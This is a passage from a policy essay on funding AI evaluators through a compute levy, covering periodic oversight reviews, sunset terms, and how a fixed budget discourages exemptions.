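Regular reviews would be safer than an expiration date. The Government Accountability Office could report every three years on whether the levy still covered the right developers, whether evaluators had found anything useful, and whether spending had shifted toward promoting AI. Congress would have to hold a hearing on the report, but the levy would continue if Congress took no action. If legislators insisted on an expiration date, ten years would be better than five, and the reserve could pay evaluators for two years after the levy expired.

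A fixed budget would also make it harder for developers to win exemptions. When Congress exempts a product from the gun tax, the wildlife fund loses money but the other payers owe no more, so they have little reason to object. Under a compute levy with a fixed budget, the agency would have to raise everyone else's rate to make up the loss. If a developer with a fifth of all taxable spending won an exemption, the others' bills would rise by a quarter, giving them a good reason to oppose it. All the developers would also want a smaller budget, so the law should set a minimum.
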